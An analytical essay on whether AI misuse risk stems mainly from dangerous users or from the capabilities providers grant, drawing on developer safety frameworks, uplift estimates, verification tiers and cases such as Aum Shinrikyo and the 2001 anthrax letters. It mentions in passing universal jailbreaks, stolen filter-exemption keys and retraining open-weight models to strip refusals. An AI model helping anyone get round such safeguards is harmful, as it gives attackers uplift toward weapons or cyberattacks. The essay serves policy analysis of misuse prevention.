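# Whether AI Misuse Risk Lies Mainly in the User or in the Capability Granted

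## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the wishes of its developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it in roughly these words and distinguishes it from misalignment, where the system itself acts against the developer's intent. Companies that sell access to large models, and the governments that regulate them, can try to prevent misuse by guarding against certain users or by controlling access to certain capabilities.

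Suppose three users send a model the same message, which contains the source code of some network software and a request to find its vulnerabilities, meaning flaws through which an intruder could break in. The first is a computer science student doing coursework. The second is a security researcher whose employer maintains the software, and whose identity and employer the provider has checked. The third is an officer in a state hacking programme, who is interested in the software because a foreign ministry runs it. The model gives all three the same list of flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" can begin a repair or a break-in, and it is hard to tell which. The same ambiguity arises in virology, where a question about why a virus culture keeps failing is an ordinary one in a vaccine laboratory.

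The danger could lie in the officer or in the list itself. The officer is the only one of the three who means harm, but has colleagues who find such flaws for a living and might well have had the list by the end of the week anyway. Somebody with a grudge and no training could never have produced the list. But most people who ask for such a list want to fix software, and a provider that withholds it leaves them worse defended.

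### The terms

An actor is the person, group or state that might use an AI system to cause harm. Analysts describe actors by their intent, skill and resources, though not always all three. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. All six measure what an actor can do rather than what it wants, so a well-funded security firm and a state hacking unit could have nearly the same profile.

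A capability is something an AI system can do for a user, such as finding software flaws or troubleshooting virology work. Uplift is the improvement in an actor's performance with AI over what the same actor achieves without it. For harmful tasks, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) sets the comparison against the search engines, open documents and ordinary software that a determined user already has. Uplift therefore belongs to a pairing of a person with a model, and a model has no single uplift of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats what a user can do with help as a function $f$ of three things, so uplift can be written as

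$$\text{uplift} = f(U, M, R) - U.$$

Here $U$ is what the user can do unaided, $M$ is what the model can do, and $R$ is the outside access available to the two together, such as tools or data. Nobody has put numbers into the function. Uplift can be negative, since an unreliable model can slow a skilled person down. A related term, marginal risk, means the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline of tools an actor is assumed to have already.

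A novice is a person with little or no training in the field concerned, but AI developers set the threshold at different levels. Zhang collected the descriptions of dangerous users in the safety policies of twelve AI companies. For chemical and biological weapons, Amazon's policy refers to someone who is not a subject matter expert, Anthropic's to people with basic technical backgrounds such as an undergraduate science degree, and that of G42, an Emirati company, to an individual with only introductory biology experience. A physicist with a doctorate would therefore be a novice under Amazon's wording but hardly under Anthropic's. Zhang also includes an intermediate category from the literature on weapons programmes, the sub-expert, who has advanced theoretical training but has never worked on a weapon. Discussions of novices and experts tend to omit sub-experts, who may be the people to worry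 about.

The sub-expert's missing knowledge is largely tacit, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives as examples the subtle visual cues that show how far a reaction has gone and the protocol steps that nobody writes down. The unwritten steps are easier to pass on, because a chat can convey a step once somebody has put it into words but cannot convey practised skill. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, accordingly credits AI systems with supplying only some kinds of tacit knowledge.

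The remaining terms concern control. A capability restriction is a refusal, a filter or a withheld model that blocks a type of output for everyone not specifically cleared for it. Customer verification means checking who a user is and what they intend; banks call it know-your-customer, or KYC. An access tier is a level of service that opens certain capabilities to users who meet certain conditions. In 2026, for instance, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels: a default with standard safeguards, a version with more precise safeguards for verified defensive work, and a specialised "Cyber" version with the most permissive behaviour and the strongest verification. Such a tier combines both tools, restricting capabilities for users outside it and requiring verification from those who want to get in. Providers therefore seldom use only one, but they differ over which to rely on more.

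Both tools depend on a provider that controls the user's access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, so no provider controls access to it. Users can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer can neither see them do it nor take the model back.

### Intent, ability and opportunity

Deliberate harm requires someone with the intent, the ability and the opportunity to do it. Opportunity includes materials, equipment, a target within reach, and enough time before anyone intervenes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models risk in a similar way. Its six-parameter model starts with the number of actors who have both the resources and the intent, then considers their technical and operational success rates,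 and then the likelihood of an epidemic and the number of deaths.

Societies have mostly tried to prevent severe harm by reducing people's intent and opportunity to cause it. According to Shah and colleagues, institutions make such harm impossible, as when police intercept an attack, or undesirable, as when the threat of prison deters people. Scarcity of skill has also helped, without anyone having to organise it.

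AI mainly changes ability. The user brings the harmful aim, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts it, and the system changes what that user can accomplish. Shah and colleagues expect that AI could also widen opportunity by helping attackers evade surveillance, and could affect intent because the prospect of doing greater damage could make an attack more tempting. These effects are plausible, but developers' tests before release overwhelmingly measure ability. Opportunity can also grow for reasons that have little to do with language models, such as the cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised laboratory kits that Anthropic points to.

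Harm requires all three factors together, so the scarcest one limits it most. The two views disagree about which factor is scarcest.

On the capability view, misuse risk depends mainly on which capabilities a provider makes available, because lack of skill is all that stops some people who want to do serious harm. On this view, providers should therefore restrict the capabilities that would supply the missing skill.

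The actor view holds that misuse risk depends mainly on who the user is, because skilled criminals and states can already cause harm and will do so whatever level of access they get. On this view, providers should scrutinise users and give those who pass freer access to capabilities.

On the capability view, ability is scarce and the mistake to avoid is giving it away. On the actor view, ability is already common among the people who matter, but competent users with harmful intent are rare, so the task is to find them. Few organisations hold either view in its pure form. Shah and colleagues aim to block bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities, which covers both actor and capability, but their procedure begins with the capability. If tests show that a model lacks it, they add no safeguards against its misuse. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) leans towards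 the actor view, arguing that risk in cybersecurity "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the signals of trust around that user and the level of access.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the argument between the two views comes from conflating claims about who is most likely to cause harm, whom AI helps most, and what a provider can observe and control.

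The most dangerous actor is not necessarily the one AI helps most. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports experts' judgements of how much AI would help attackers at the level of a cybercrime syndicate gain initial access to a target's systems. The experts repeatedly cited the attackers' high baseline success rate, 60%, as a limit on what AI could add. A group that already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by at most 40 percentage points, while a beginner who almost always fails has room to improve by nearly 100.

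That ceiling applies only to the success rate, but harm also depends on how often a group attacks and how much damage each success does. AI could barely change a syndicate's success rate and still let it mount three times as many attacks. Something like this seems to have happened already, since Bengio and colleagues find that AI has so far mostly sped up or enlarged existing kinds of cyberattack. A large uplift can also be harmless, as when a beginner gets ten times further than before but still fails. The question "Whom does AI help most?" therefore can't be answered without specifying how the help is measured.

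The claim about observation and control is different in kind because it concerns the provider's position rather than dangerous people. A provider can see an account, the text of the requests, and perhaps a payment record, but not the user's laboratory or motive. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that the model typically cannot verify who is asking. It recommends imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and choosing the reply that would be the best policy for all of them. The model can answer a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, because most of the senders are curious or careful and the few with bad intentions learn little that they could not find online. Other tasks are so hazardous that the model should decline even if only one user in a million would use the answer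 to cause harm.

A little algebra makes the reasoning plainer. Let $p$ be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, $H$ the harm the answer adds when one of them has it, and $B$ its benefit to each of the rest. Refusing everyone is the better policy when

$$pH > (1-p)B.$$

With $p$ at one in a million, $H$ has to be about a million times $B$. That ratio is absurd for most requests but believable for help with a weapon that could start a pandemic. Customer verification lowers $p$ among the users who pass. A capability restriction gives up $B$ to avoid $H$, without changing $p$.

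This reasoning does not require novices to be the main threat, and showing that one group is more dangerous does not settle what a provider should do. A provider could believe that states and organised criminals do nearly all the damage and still restrict a capability, because it cannot tell which accounts belong to them. It could also believe that capabilities matter enormously and still put its effort into verification, because refusing everyone would leave too many defenders without the capability. Governments also hold some of the knowledge that providers lack, and Anthropic acknowledges their expertise on the plans and intentions of threat actors.

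### Where scrutiny begins, and in which domain

In practice, the answer determines whether a provider first screens requests or customers. A provider that starts with requests sorts them by subject and looks into the person only when the subject is sensitive. It typically errs by turning away honest users, such as vaccine researchers. If the provider instead vets customers first and uses the result to decide what each may ask, the typical mistake is to admit someone like an intelligence officer with a convincing employer.

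Both approaches are in use. Anthropic wants Claude to withhold content that would give real help towards a biological weapon, even when the user is probably doing legitimate vaccine research. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach to cybersecurity in April 2026 as moving from restricting what its models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

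One of these examples comes from biology and the other from cybersecurity, the two domains where most of the evidence lies, and there are reasons to expect the answer to differ between them. Making a biological weapon takes equipment, regulated materials and considerable laboratory skill. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly empowers experts or novices. A cyberattack, by contrast, can be entirely digital. Skilled attackers are already active, and defenders need many of the same capabilities, so restricting those capabilities does more harm than it would in biology.

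Biology and cybersecurity also have different kinds of evidence. Law and treaties limit what researchers may test in biology, so they often use comparison groups to measure how much AI helps non-attackers perform similar but harmless laboratory tasks. In cybersecurity, evidence about attackers' use of AI comes largely from incident reports and threat intelligence, which describe real criminals and state groups but rarely show what those groups would have managed without AI. CSET's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that even within biology, a safeguard that works in one case is unlikely to work for all actors and scenarios. Applying a result from one domain to another is riskier still. For example, a provider could not use proof that novices gain a great deal from AI in virology to decide how closely to vet professional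 testers of corporate networks.

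## The case that the risk lies in the capability

People who want to kill a great many others usually need training to do it, and on the capability view, this has long protected the public. Klempner (2026), who works at Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that mass-casualty attacks have been "more constrained by extremists' capability than by their motivation". If the claim is right, a model that supplies the missing skill removes a barrier that nobody can quickly replace.

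Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets out the same worry in more detail. It begins with individuals and small groups of modest means who sometimes attempt mass murder, for motives that are not always known. Terrorists have seldom used chemical or biological weapons, and have killed few people with them, but Anthropic is concerned that capable models "could raise novices to the level of experts". It would treat even a fairly modest rise in this risk as a high priority, because defences against such weapons are hard to build and an attack might come without early warning signs.

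Anthropic uses the same reasoning to decide which weapons to worry about. It used to group chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones, but now concentrates on the first two because knowledge can speed up their development far more. Someone who wants a nuclear weapon still has to obtain the material. Anthropic ranks pathogens that could cause a pandemic above chemicals because a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give police chances to notice. The capability view is therefore strongest for weapons that few people have the skill to make and that could do enormous damage in a single attack.

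Klempner adds a point about persistence. Plots fail partly because people give up, and Klempner proposes that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. The number who carry on, $N$, would then be inversely proportional to the effort, $E$:

$$N(E) = N_0\,\frac{E_0}{E},$$

where $N_0$ people persist at effort $E_0$. A model that cut the effort to a quarter would leave four times as many people still trying, even if it told them nothing they could not have found elsewhere. The rule is too neat to take literally. But if the direction is right, a model can add to the danger merely by saving people trouble.

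### Why restrict the request and not the person

These points alone do not show that a provider should restrict capabilities rather than scrutinise users. That conclusion also depends on what the provider can see.

Someone who opens an account for help growing a pathogen could give their real name, use a valid payment card, and have no criminal record because they have not done anything yet. Customer verification would confirm their identity and find nothing wrong. But to get a model's help with a dangerous step, they have to describe that step to the model. Anthropic's "classifier guards" monitor requests and replies in real time and block information needed for the kind of attack the guards are meant to prevent.

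Providers can see every request but cannot always tell when one is dangerous. Klempner points out that a long conversation can become dangerous through steps that each look reasonable, and that a model which refuses one stage of a weapons project while helping with the others "has not refused anything meaningful". Klempner wants developers to judge whether a legitimate user would have any reason to hold the whole conversation. That judgment is already a guess about intent, though it is based on much better evidence than a sign-up form.

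The last step in the argument is that a block applies to every user without an exemption, including people no intelligence agency has heard of, and nobody has to identify them first. Verification fails when the provider wrongly admits a customer, who then gets the full capability. Credentials can also leak. Anthropic pays contractors to watch criminal markets for access keys stolen from organisations it has exempted from its filters.

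Restrictions can fail all at once too. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, and it works for anyone who learns it. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for each new one, and reported in February that more than 100 hackers a month had been looking. A block also applies only to the provider's own service, so a determined user can switch to an open-weight model. Klempner replies that open models lag furthest behind on the hardest technical problems, and that switching to one and stripping out its safeguards takes the kind of effort that makes people give up. This reply is fair for an isolated amateur but poor for an organised group, and it gets weaker as open models improve.

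### How developers' frameworks build the argument in

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out the safeguards they plan to add once a model can do certain dangerous things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also has two, abbreviated CB-1 and CB-2.

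| Threshold | Actor the developer has in mind | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, produce a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
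| Anthropic: non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees | Help them significantly to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic: novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Stand in for that specialist, so that the team can design and use a new weapon from start to finish |

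Both companies ask what the model could help a certain kind of person do. If the potential harm is serious enough, they add safeguards that also cover ordinary users, without waiting for evidence that a dangerous person has signed up. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to computer security. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a model as a risk if it could enable large-scale attacks, either by lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or by increasing the damage an attack can do.

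The assumed actor still matters because it determines how strong the safeguards must be. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, it recommends a higher standard, under which even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen copy.

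The two higher thresholds hardly concern novices. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from the world's top universities. Such a team lacks only a specialist whose skills perhaps a few hundred people in the world could match. To cross the threshold, a model would have to replace that specialist for a team whose AI help would otherwise be limited to the best models of 2023, and the resulting weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* also covers highly skilled actors, along with people with minimal expertise who might recreate known threats.

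The capability view therefore covers experts as well as amateurs. It depends on there being people who have the intent but lack some skill, which can be basic laboratory technique or something that only a few hundred people possess. The second half of OpenAI's Critical threshold goes further, to a model that could run the whole process by itself. The result $f(U, M, R)$ would then no longer depend on $U$, the user's own ability. Attackers' lack of skill would no longer protect anyone, and defenders would have to rely on controlling access to the model and the equipment.

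Anthropic has changed which experts it means. In March 2025, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026), it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By February 2026 the threshold covered moderately resourced actors in general, including teams backed by experts, and weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The current wording, revised in May, doesn't mention states, and harm on the scale of COVID-19 is now sufficient. The threshold now describes a scarce skill rather than a type of organisation, which fits the capability view better than the original did.

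### Which models have reached the thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached the non-novel threshold but not the novel one. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the novel threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes the system card at length.

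Developers have treated models as passing the lower threshold without being sure that they do. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, passed, and that it had assumed earlier models did in order to be conservative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that the company applied its safeguards for High capability to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Both developers restricted these models because they could not rule out the danger. That policy is defensible when the possible harm is so large, but the safeguards don't prove that novices can now make weapons.

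Anthropic has found it harder to judge whether its models could help produce novel weapons. In February 2026 it did not think that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could help well-resourced actors do so. When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic still placed the model below its threshold for this risk, but called the judgement much less clear than before and thought that an unsafeguarded version could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also widened the biology safeguards without waiting for a model to reach the threshold. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold mostly because of the model's poor judgement. It found the model weak at original ideas and strategy, and prone to mistakes that take expertise to catch.

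These verdicts depend heavily on a small number of human testers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on exercises in which people tried to get strategic judgement and expert-level ideas out of the model. Two chemistry experts rated the help from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to state what higher score on Mythos 5.2 would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. This matters for the capability view because a provider that plans to restrict a capability when it becomes dangerous has to notice in time.

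### Whether know-how is really what attackers lack

The argument depends on would-be attackers lacking know-how that text can convey. Klempner's own example, Aum Shinrikyo, gives some reason to doubt this. The Japanese cult, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had money and plenty of motivation but still failed frequently. Klempner attributes these failures to a lack of the tacit knowledge needed to get a result from a written protocol. If published papers were not enough for Aum, a model that repeats them would not have been enough either.

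Proponents of the capability view reply that a model does more than repeat papers. A reader cannot learn from a virology paper why their own culture died, as Klempner notes, but a model may be able to work it out from the reader's description. Anthropic similarly contrasts a website, which is no help when an unfamiliar process goes wrong, with an assistant that can respond on the spot. This argument seems right for troubleshooting but is less convincing for manual and visual skills.

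Anthropic also cites a small laboratory pilot from 2024, in which all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic protocols, including those who had only the internet. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people suppose. But the participants with Claude showed no sign of an advantage, and if beginners can manage with a search engine, they don't need the model. The pilot therefore weakens the capability view about as much as it supports it, and it was too small, and its tasks too simple, to settle the question.

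Later testing raised a different difficulty for the capability view. Mythos 5.1 sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, or presented guesses as if they were actual figures. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while those who did not tended to carry them forward. Novices therefore get the least reliable help where they cannot check it. Defenders of the capability view can fairly answer that nobody should rely on a product's mistakes for protection when its maker is working to remove them.

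The reply ultimately rests on precaution. Anthropic concedes in its *Risk Report* that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, and that it is unsure how skilled the likely attackers are. OpenAI accepts that access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still a barrier, but adds that such barriers are "not absolute". Doubts like these reduce $H$, the harm that an answer adds in the wrong hands, without bringing it to zero. If a model's advice has only a one in ten chance of making the difference, $H$ falls to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. A tenth may still justify refusing everyone if the weapon could start a pandemic, but it may well not for a poison that could kill a few people. Precaution therefore supports restrictions on a short list of extreme capabilities and little else.

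### What about everyone else who asks?

A restriction that applies to every user also stops students, doctors and researchers, and the filters have blocked a great deal of harmless work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic still thought the model safe to offer without so many of its blocks, most of those it dropped had presumably been stopping people who posed little danger.

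People who hold this view have two answers. The first is to narrow the restriction, as Anthropic did in August. That helps a botanist but not a virologist, whose ordinary work is still restricted.

The virologist can be given an exemption. By February 2026 Anthropic was vetting customers by hand and lifting its filters for those whose legitimate work required it. One large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Since November 2025 Anthropic has exempted individual employees of large organisations who can show a need, instead of the whole organisation as before. It now sells its most capable model on the same principle. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations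 doing biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Klempner, who stresses capability, also thinks that blanket refusal cannot last, and suggests reserving advanced capabilities for users whose identity has been verified to some degree.

Exemptions answer the objection, but they concede a good deal to the actor view. A provider that grants them accepts that it can sometimes learn enough about a person to give them the dangerous capability. The capability view then amounts to a default of refusal. For anyone who gets an exemption, preventing misuse depends on the vetting instead of the filter. Anthropic is willing to serve its models without these filters to as many authorised holders of US Secret and Top Secret clearances as it has the capacity for, and millions of people hold such clearances.

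## The case that the risk lies in the actor

A provider that lifts its filters for a cleared customer relies on its judgement of that customer. The actor view makes this exception the general approach, on the grounds that most people who could do serious harm never try. The few who do tend to have training, money or an institution behind them, so a filter meant for beginners mostly misses them.

### Many people could, but hardly any would

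In GovAI's model of bioterrorism, Luca Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could already engineer a virus without anyone stopping them, and that fewer than one in a million of them would try in a given year. Even at one in a million, there would be about one attempt every eleven years. The estimate of 89,000 is uncertain, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000, but ability is clearly far more common than intent. Righetti also treats biologists with laboratory doctorates as about ten times as likely to try as people with only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering.

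People who plan large terrorist attacks are often well educated. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), revisits a study he did with Swati Pandey of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, from the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 to the London bombings of 2005. Every mastermind had a university degree. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and most of those had taken scientific or technical degrees.

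An engineering degree is not training in weapons, though, and many killings take no training. Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, whom no terrorist group had trained, shot and killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters of 2001. So the link between training and serious harm holds only for weapons that are hard to make. This does not help the capability view, since no AI provider could have prevented the shooting by withholding a capability.

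### The lone amateur and everyone else

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) welcomes AI companies' work on pandemics but argues that the companies and their advisers are preoccupied with a single "lone wolf virus terrorist", while states and terrorist groups get dangerously little study. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank.

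Hersman and Nelson also object that some companies publish only a test of pandemic risk. Making sarin or a homemade bomb involves different technical steps from making a virus, so that test is little help in judging the risk of either. They want separate tests for each kind of weapon, and because that means more work on capabilities, they are not pure advocates of the actor view.

Their remedy still focuses mostly on actors. Companies lack classified intelligence on which states and groups want which weapons. Governments have it but can't see suspicious behaviour in customers' accounts. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with the right clearances could look at both. They also suspect that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. An analyst who follows the person could notice the progression, whereas a filter tuned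 to pandemics would miss the chemical rehearsal.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) returned to the problem after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 in June 2026. The government and the company had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went. Hersman expects biology to be harder than cybersecurity, where attacks are common and channels for sharing information already exist. Known biological cases are rare, and companies and governments have no established way to discuss them.

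The charge of neglect is slightly overstated, since the higher thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic cover experts. But it fits Righetti's report well, because the report covers only lone attackers and very small groups and leaves anthrax and state programmes to separate analysis.

Organised groups often want routine help from a model. A weapons programme has to buy equipment, translate manuals, write software and plan journeys. Hersman and Nelson warn that AI can help people get round export controls and conceal their activities, and much of that is office work. A provider could hardly withhold translation or planning from everyone and still have a product to sell. This is perhaps the best argument for looking at the user, because the same customs form can be harmless or alarming depending on the importer.

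Terrorist groups already use such help. According to Bergen, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram, which had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Islamic State members had trained them in person. None of this use involved weapons of mass destruction. But explosives are a poor example of an unrestricted capability, because providers try to block help with them, though they don't always succeed. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

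### A cult and an insider

Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons before it turned to sarin. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the effort with the help of key insiders, and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises the findings. The head of the programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology. Another senior member was a doctor, and the cult spent millions of dollars on its weapons. From 1990 it brewed hundreds of tonnes of what it hoped was botulinum toxin, then turned to anthrax, and sprayed both around Tokyo. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, including a member who slipped into a fermenting tank.

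The cult probably never had a potent strain of either bacterium. Its chief biologist knew viruses but had little practical experience with bacteria, so he is a good example of Zhang's sub-expert. Danzig remarked in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

Aum's case is a problem for the actor view because a determined, wealthy and fairly well-trained group failed for lack of a capability. An AI assistant might have detected contamination in the cult's tanks. But Bleek thinks other obstacles, including crude sprayers, would have stopped the cult even if it had had a potent strain.

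The case supports the actor view better on warning signs. Before the biological programme began, cult members had murdered a disillusioned follower, and then a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. When the cult sprayed its anthrax slurry from a rooftop, neighbours complained of the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 subway attack. The police had reason to investigate the cult more closely, even without specialist knowledge of biology.

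The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and sickened 17. The FBI concluded that they came from a man who already had the capability to carry out the attack. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) names Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, as the sole culprit. Ivins had a doctorate and more than 50 publications on anthrax, had worked at the laboratory for 27 years by the time he died, and controlled the flask to which investigators traced the spores.

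No court tested the case against Ivins, because he killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported a committee's finding that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the origin of the anthrax. The FBI and the Department of Justice replied jointly that they had based their conclusion on the whole investigation.

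If the FBI was right, Ivins's job gave him the skill and the material. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, grants that an ungoverned model could help someone handle, grow and store a pathogen, but sees getting the right strain and dispersing it as big obstacles. Ivins already had the strain in his laboratory's refrigerator, so restricting a chatbot's capabilities would have made no difference to him.

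Vetting didn't stop Ivins either. CBS News' *Panel*, an Associated Press story from 2011, describes an expert review that found his psychiatric history should have kept him away from anthrax. He left that history off his annual medical forms. He gave investigators the name of a psychiatrist he had seen, but they never interviewed her. In September 2004, three years after the letters, the Army granted him a security clearance. A provider that lifts its filters for people with clearances, as Anthropic is willing to do, would have had no obvious reason to turn him down.

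As many as 419 people besides Ivins could have got at the flask or at spores from it, according to the news organisation ProPublica, and the FBI ruled them all out. They had much the same access as he did, so access and credentials could not have singled him out. Colleagues saw his condition worsen in his last months at the laboratory and reported nothing. If the actor view means only checking credentials once, before granting access, it would fail in the same way, so it also has to include attention to what people do afterwards.

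### Who becomes dangerous first

Most trials of AI in biology recruit novices. People who think the risk lies in the actor object that these trials would reveal the danger too late, because a model will make trained people dangerous before it does the same for beginners.

The reasoning follows from $f(U, M, R)$, the function for what a user can do with a model's help. Say that a person becomes dangerous when the result reaches some level $D$:

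$$f(U, M, R) \ge D.$$

If more capable users get better results from the same model, then the model has to supply less as a user's own ability, $U$, increases. Suppose that the threshold for danger, $D$, is 100, and that without help a novice scores 10 and a virologist scores 90. If a model adds 50 points for the novice and 15 for the virologist, the novice reaches 60 and the virologist reaches 105. The novice gains more than three times as much, but only the virologist becomes dangerous. A trial that recruited only novices would correctly find that none of them could do the job, but it would miss the danger from the virologist.

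*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. That is good news about novices using models from mid-2025, but it is little evidence of how much AI would help a virologist.

Trained users may also gain more in absolute terms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, and that experts can use AI to work in neighbouring fields. Aum's virologist needed that kind of help. Anthropic's finding that knowledgeable users caught more of Mythos 5.1's mistakes is consistent with this.

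Experts who are already past the threshold $D$, as Ivins was, give no early warning, because a model cannot move them across it. The people to test are those who fall slightly short of $D$. A model that could do the whole job itself would take everyone past $D$ at once, so no one's results would give early warning.

Evidence from cybersecurity is less clear. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found no clear link between attackers' skill and how much AI raised the risk from them. According to language models standing in for human experts, the AI tools then available might hinder or mislead the most skilled attackers in its scenarios. These estimates date from December 2025, before Mythos 5, which Anthropic initially held back because of its cybersecurity capabilities. They give reason to doubt that AI always helps experts most, but they are probably not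 a good guide to current models.

Few developers collect this kind of warning. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rates trials with experts as the most relevant to risk of the biology tests it compares, but found that only Anthropic ran them. Those trials followed no common standard, and outsiders could not replicate them. Even though experts cross the line first, they are not necessarily the larger danger overall, because novices are far more numerous. Comparing the two groups requires something like a risk-chain model, which multiplies together each group's size, intent and ability.

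### Too little history, and states that need no help

When Bleek wrote, Aum and the anthrax letters were the only known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread an aerosolised biological weapon, and two cases are a weak basis for any rule. Both also happened when only trained people could seriously try, so they can't show what will happen once a model supplies some of the training.

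Most of the terrorist weapons in Bergen's history failed, but he expects AI and synthetic biology to change that. He cites tests by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which about a third of 27 models gave real assistance towards making a weapon of mass destruction or planning an attack with one. Righetti estimates what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The number of people able to make such a virus would rise from 89,000 to about 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

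Supporters of the actor view can reply that these forecasts still concern people with some education. Bergen worries about terrorists who have often been to university, and Righetti's threshold concerns graduates. They can add that most attackers prefer methods they know will work, such as guns and vehicles. Both points are fair, but they don't fully answer the objection. Righetti assumes that AI would also make graduates more willing to try, but most of the added risk comes from the larger number who could succeed. As that number grows, the rarity of intent protects the public less. History therefore justifies close attention to trained people now, but it offers little assurance about untrained people in a few years.

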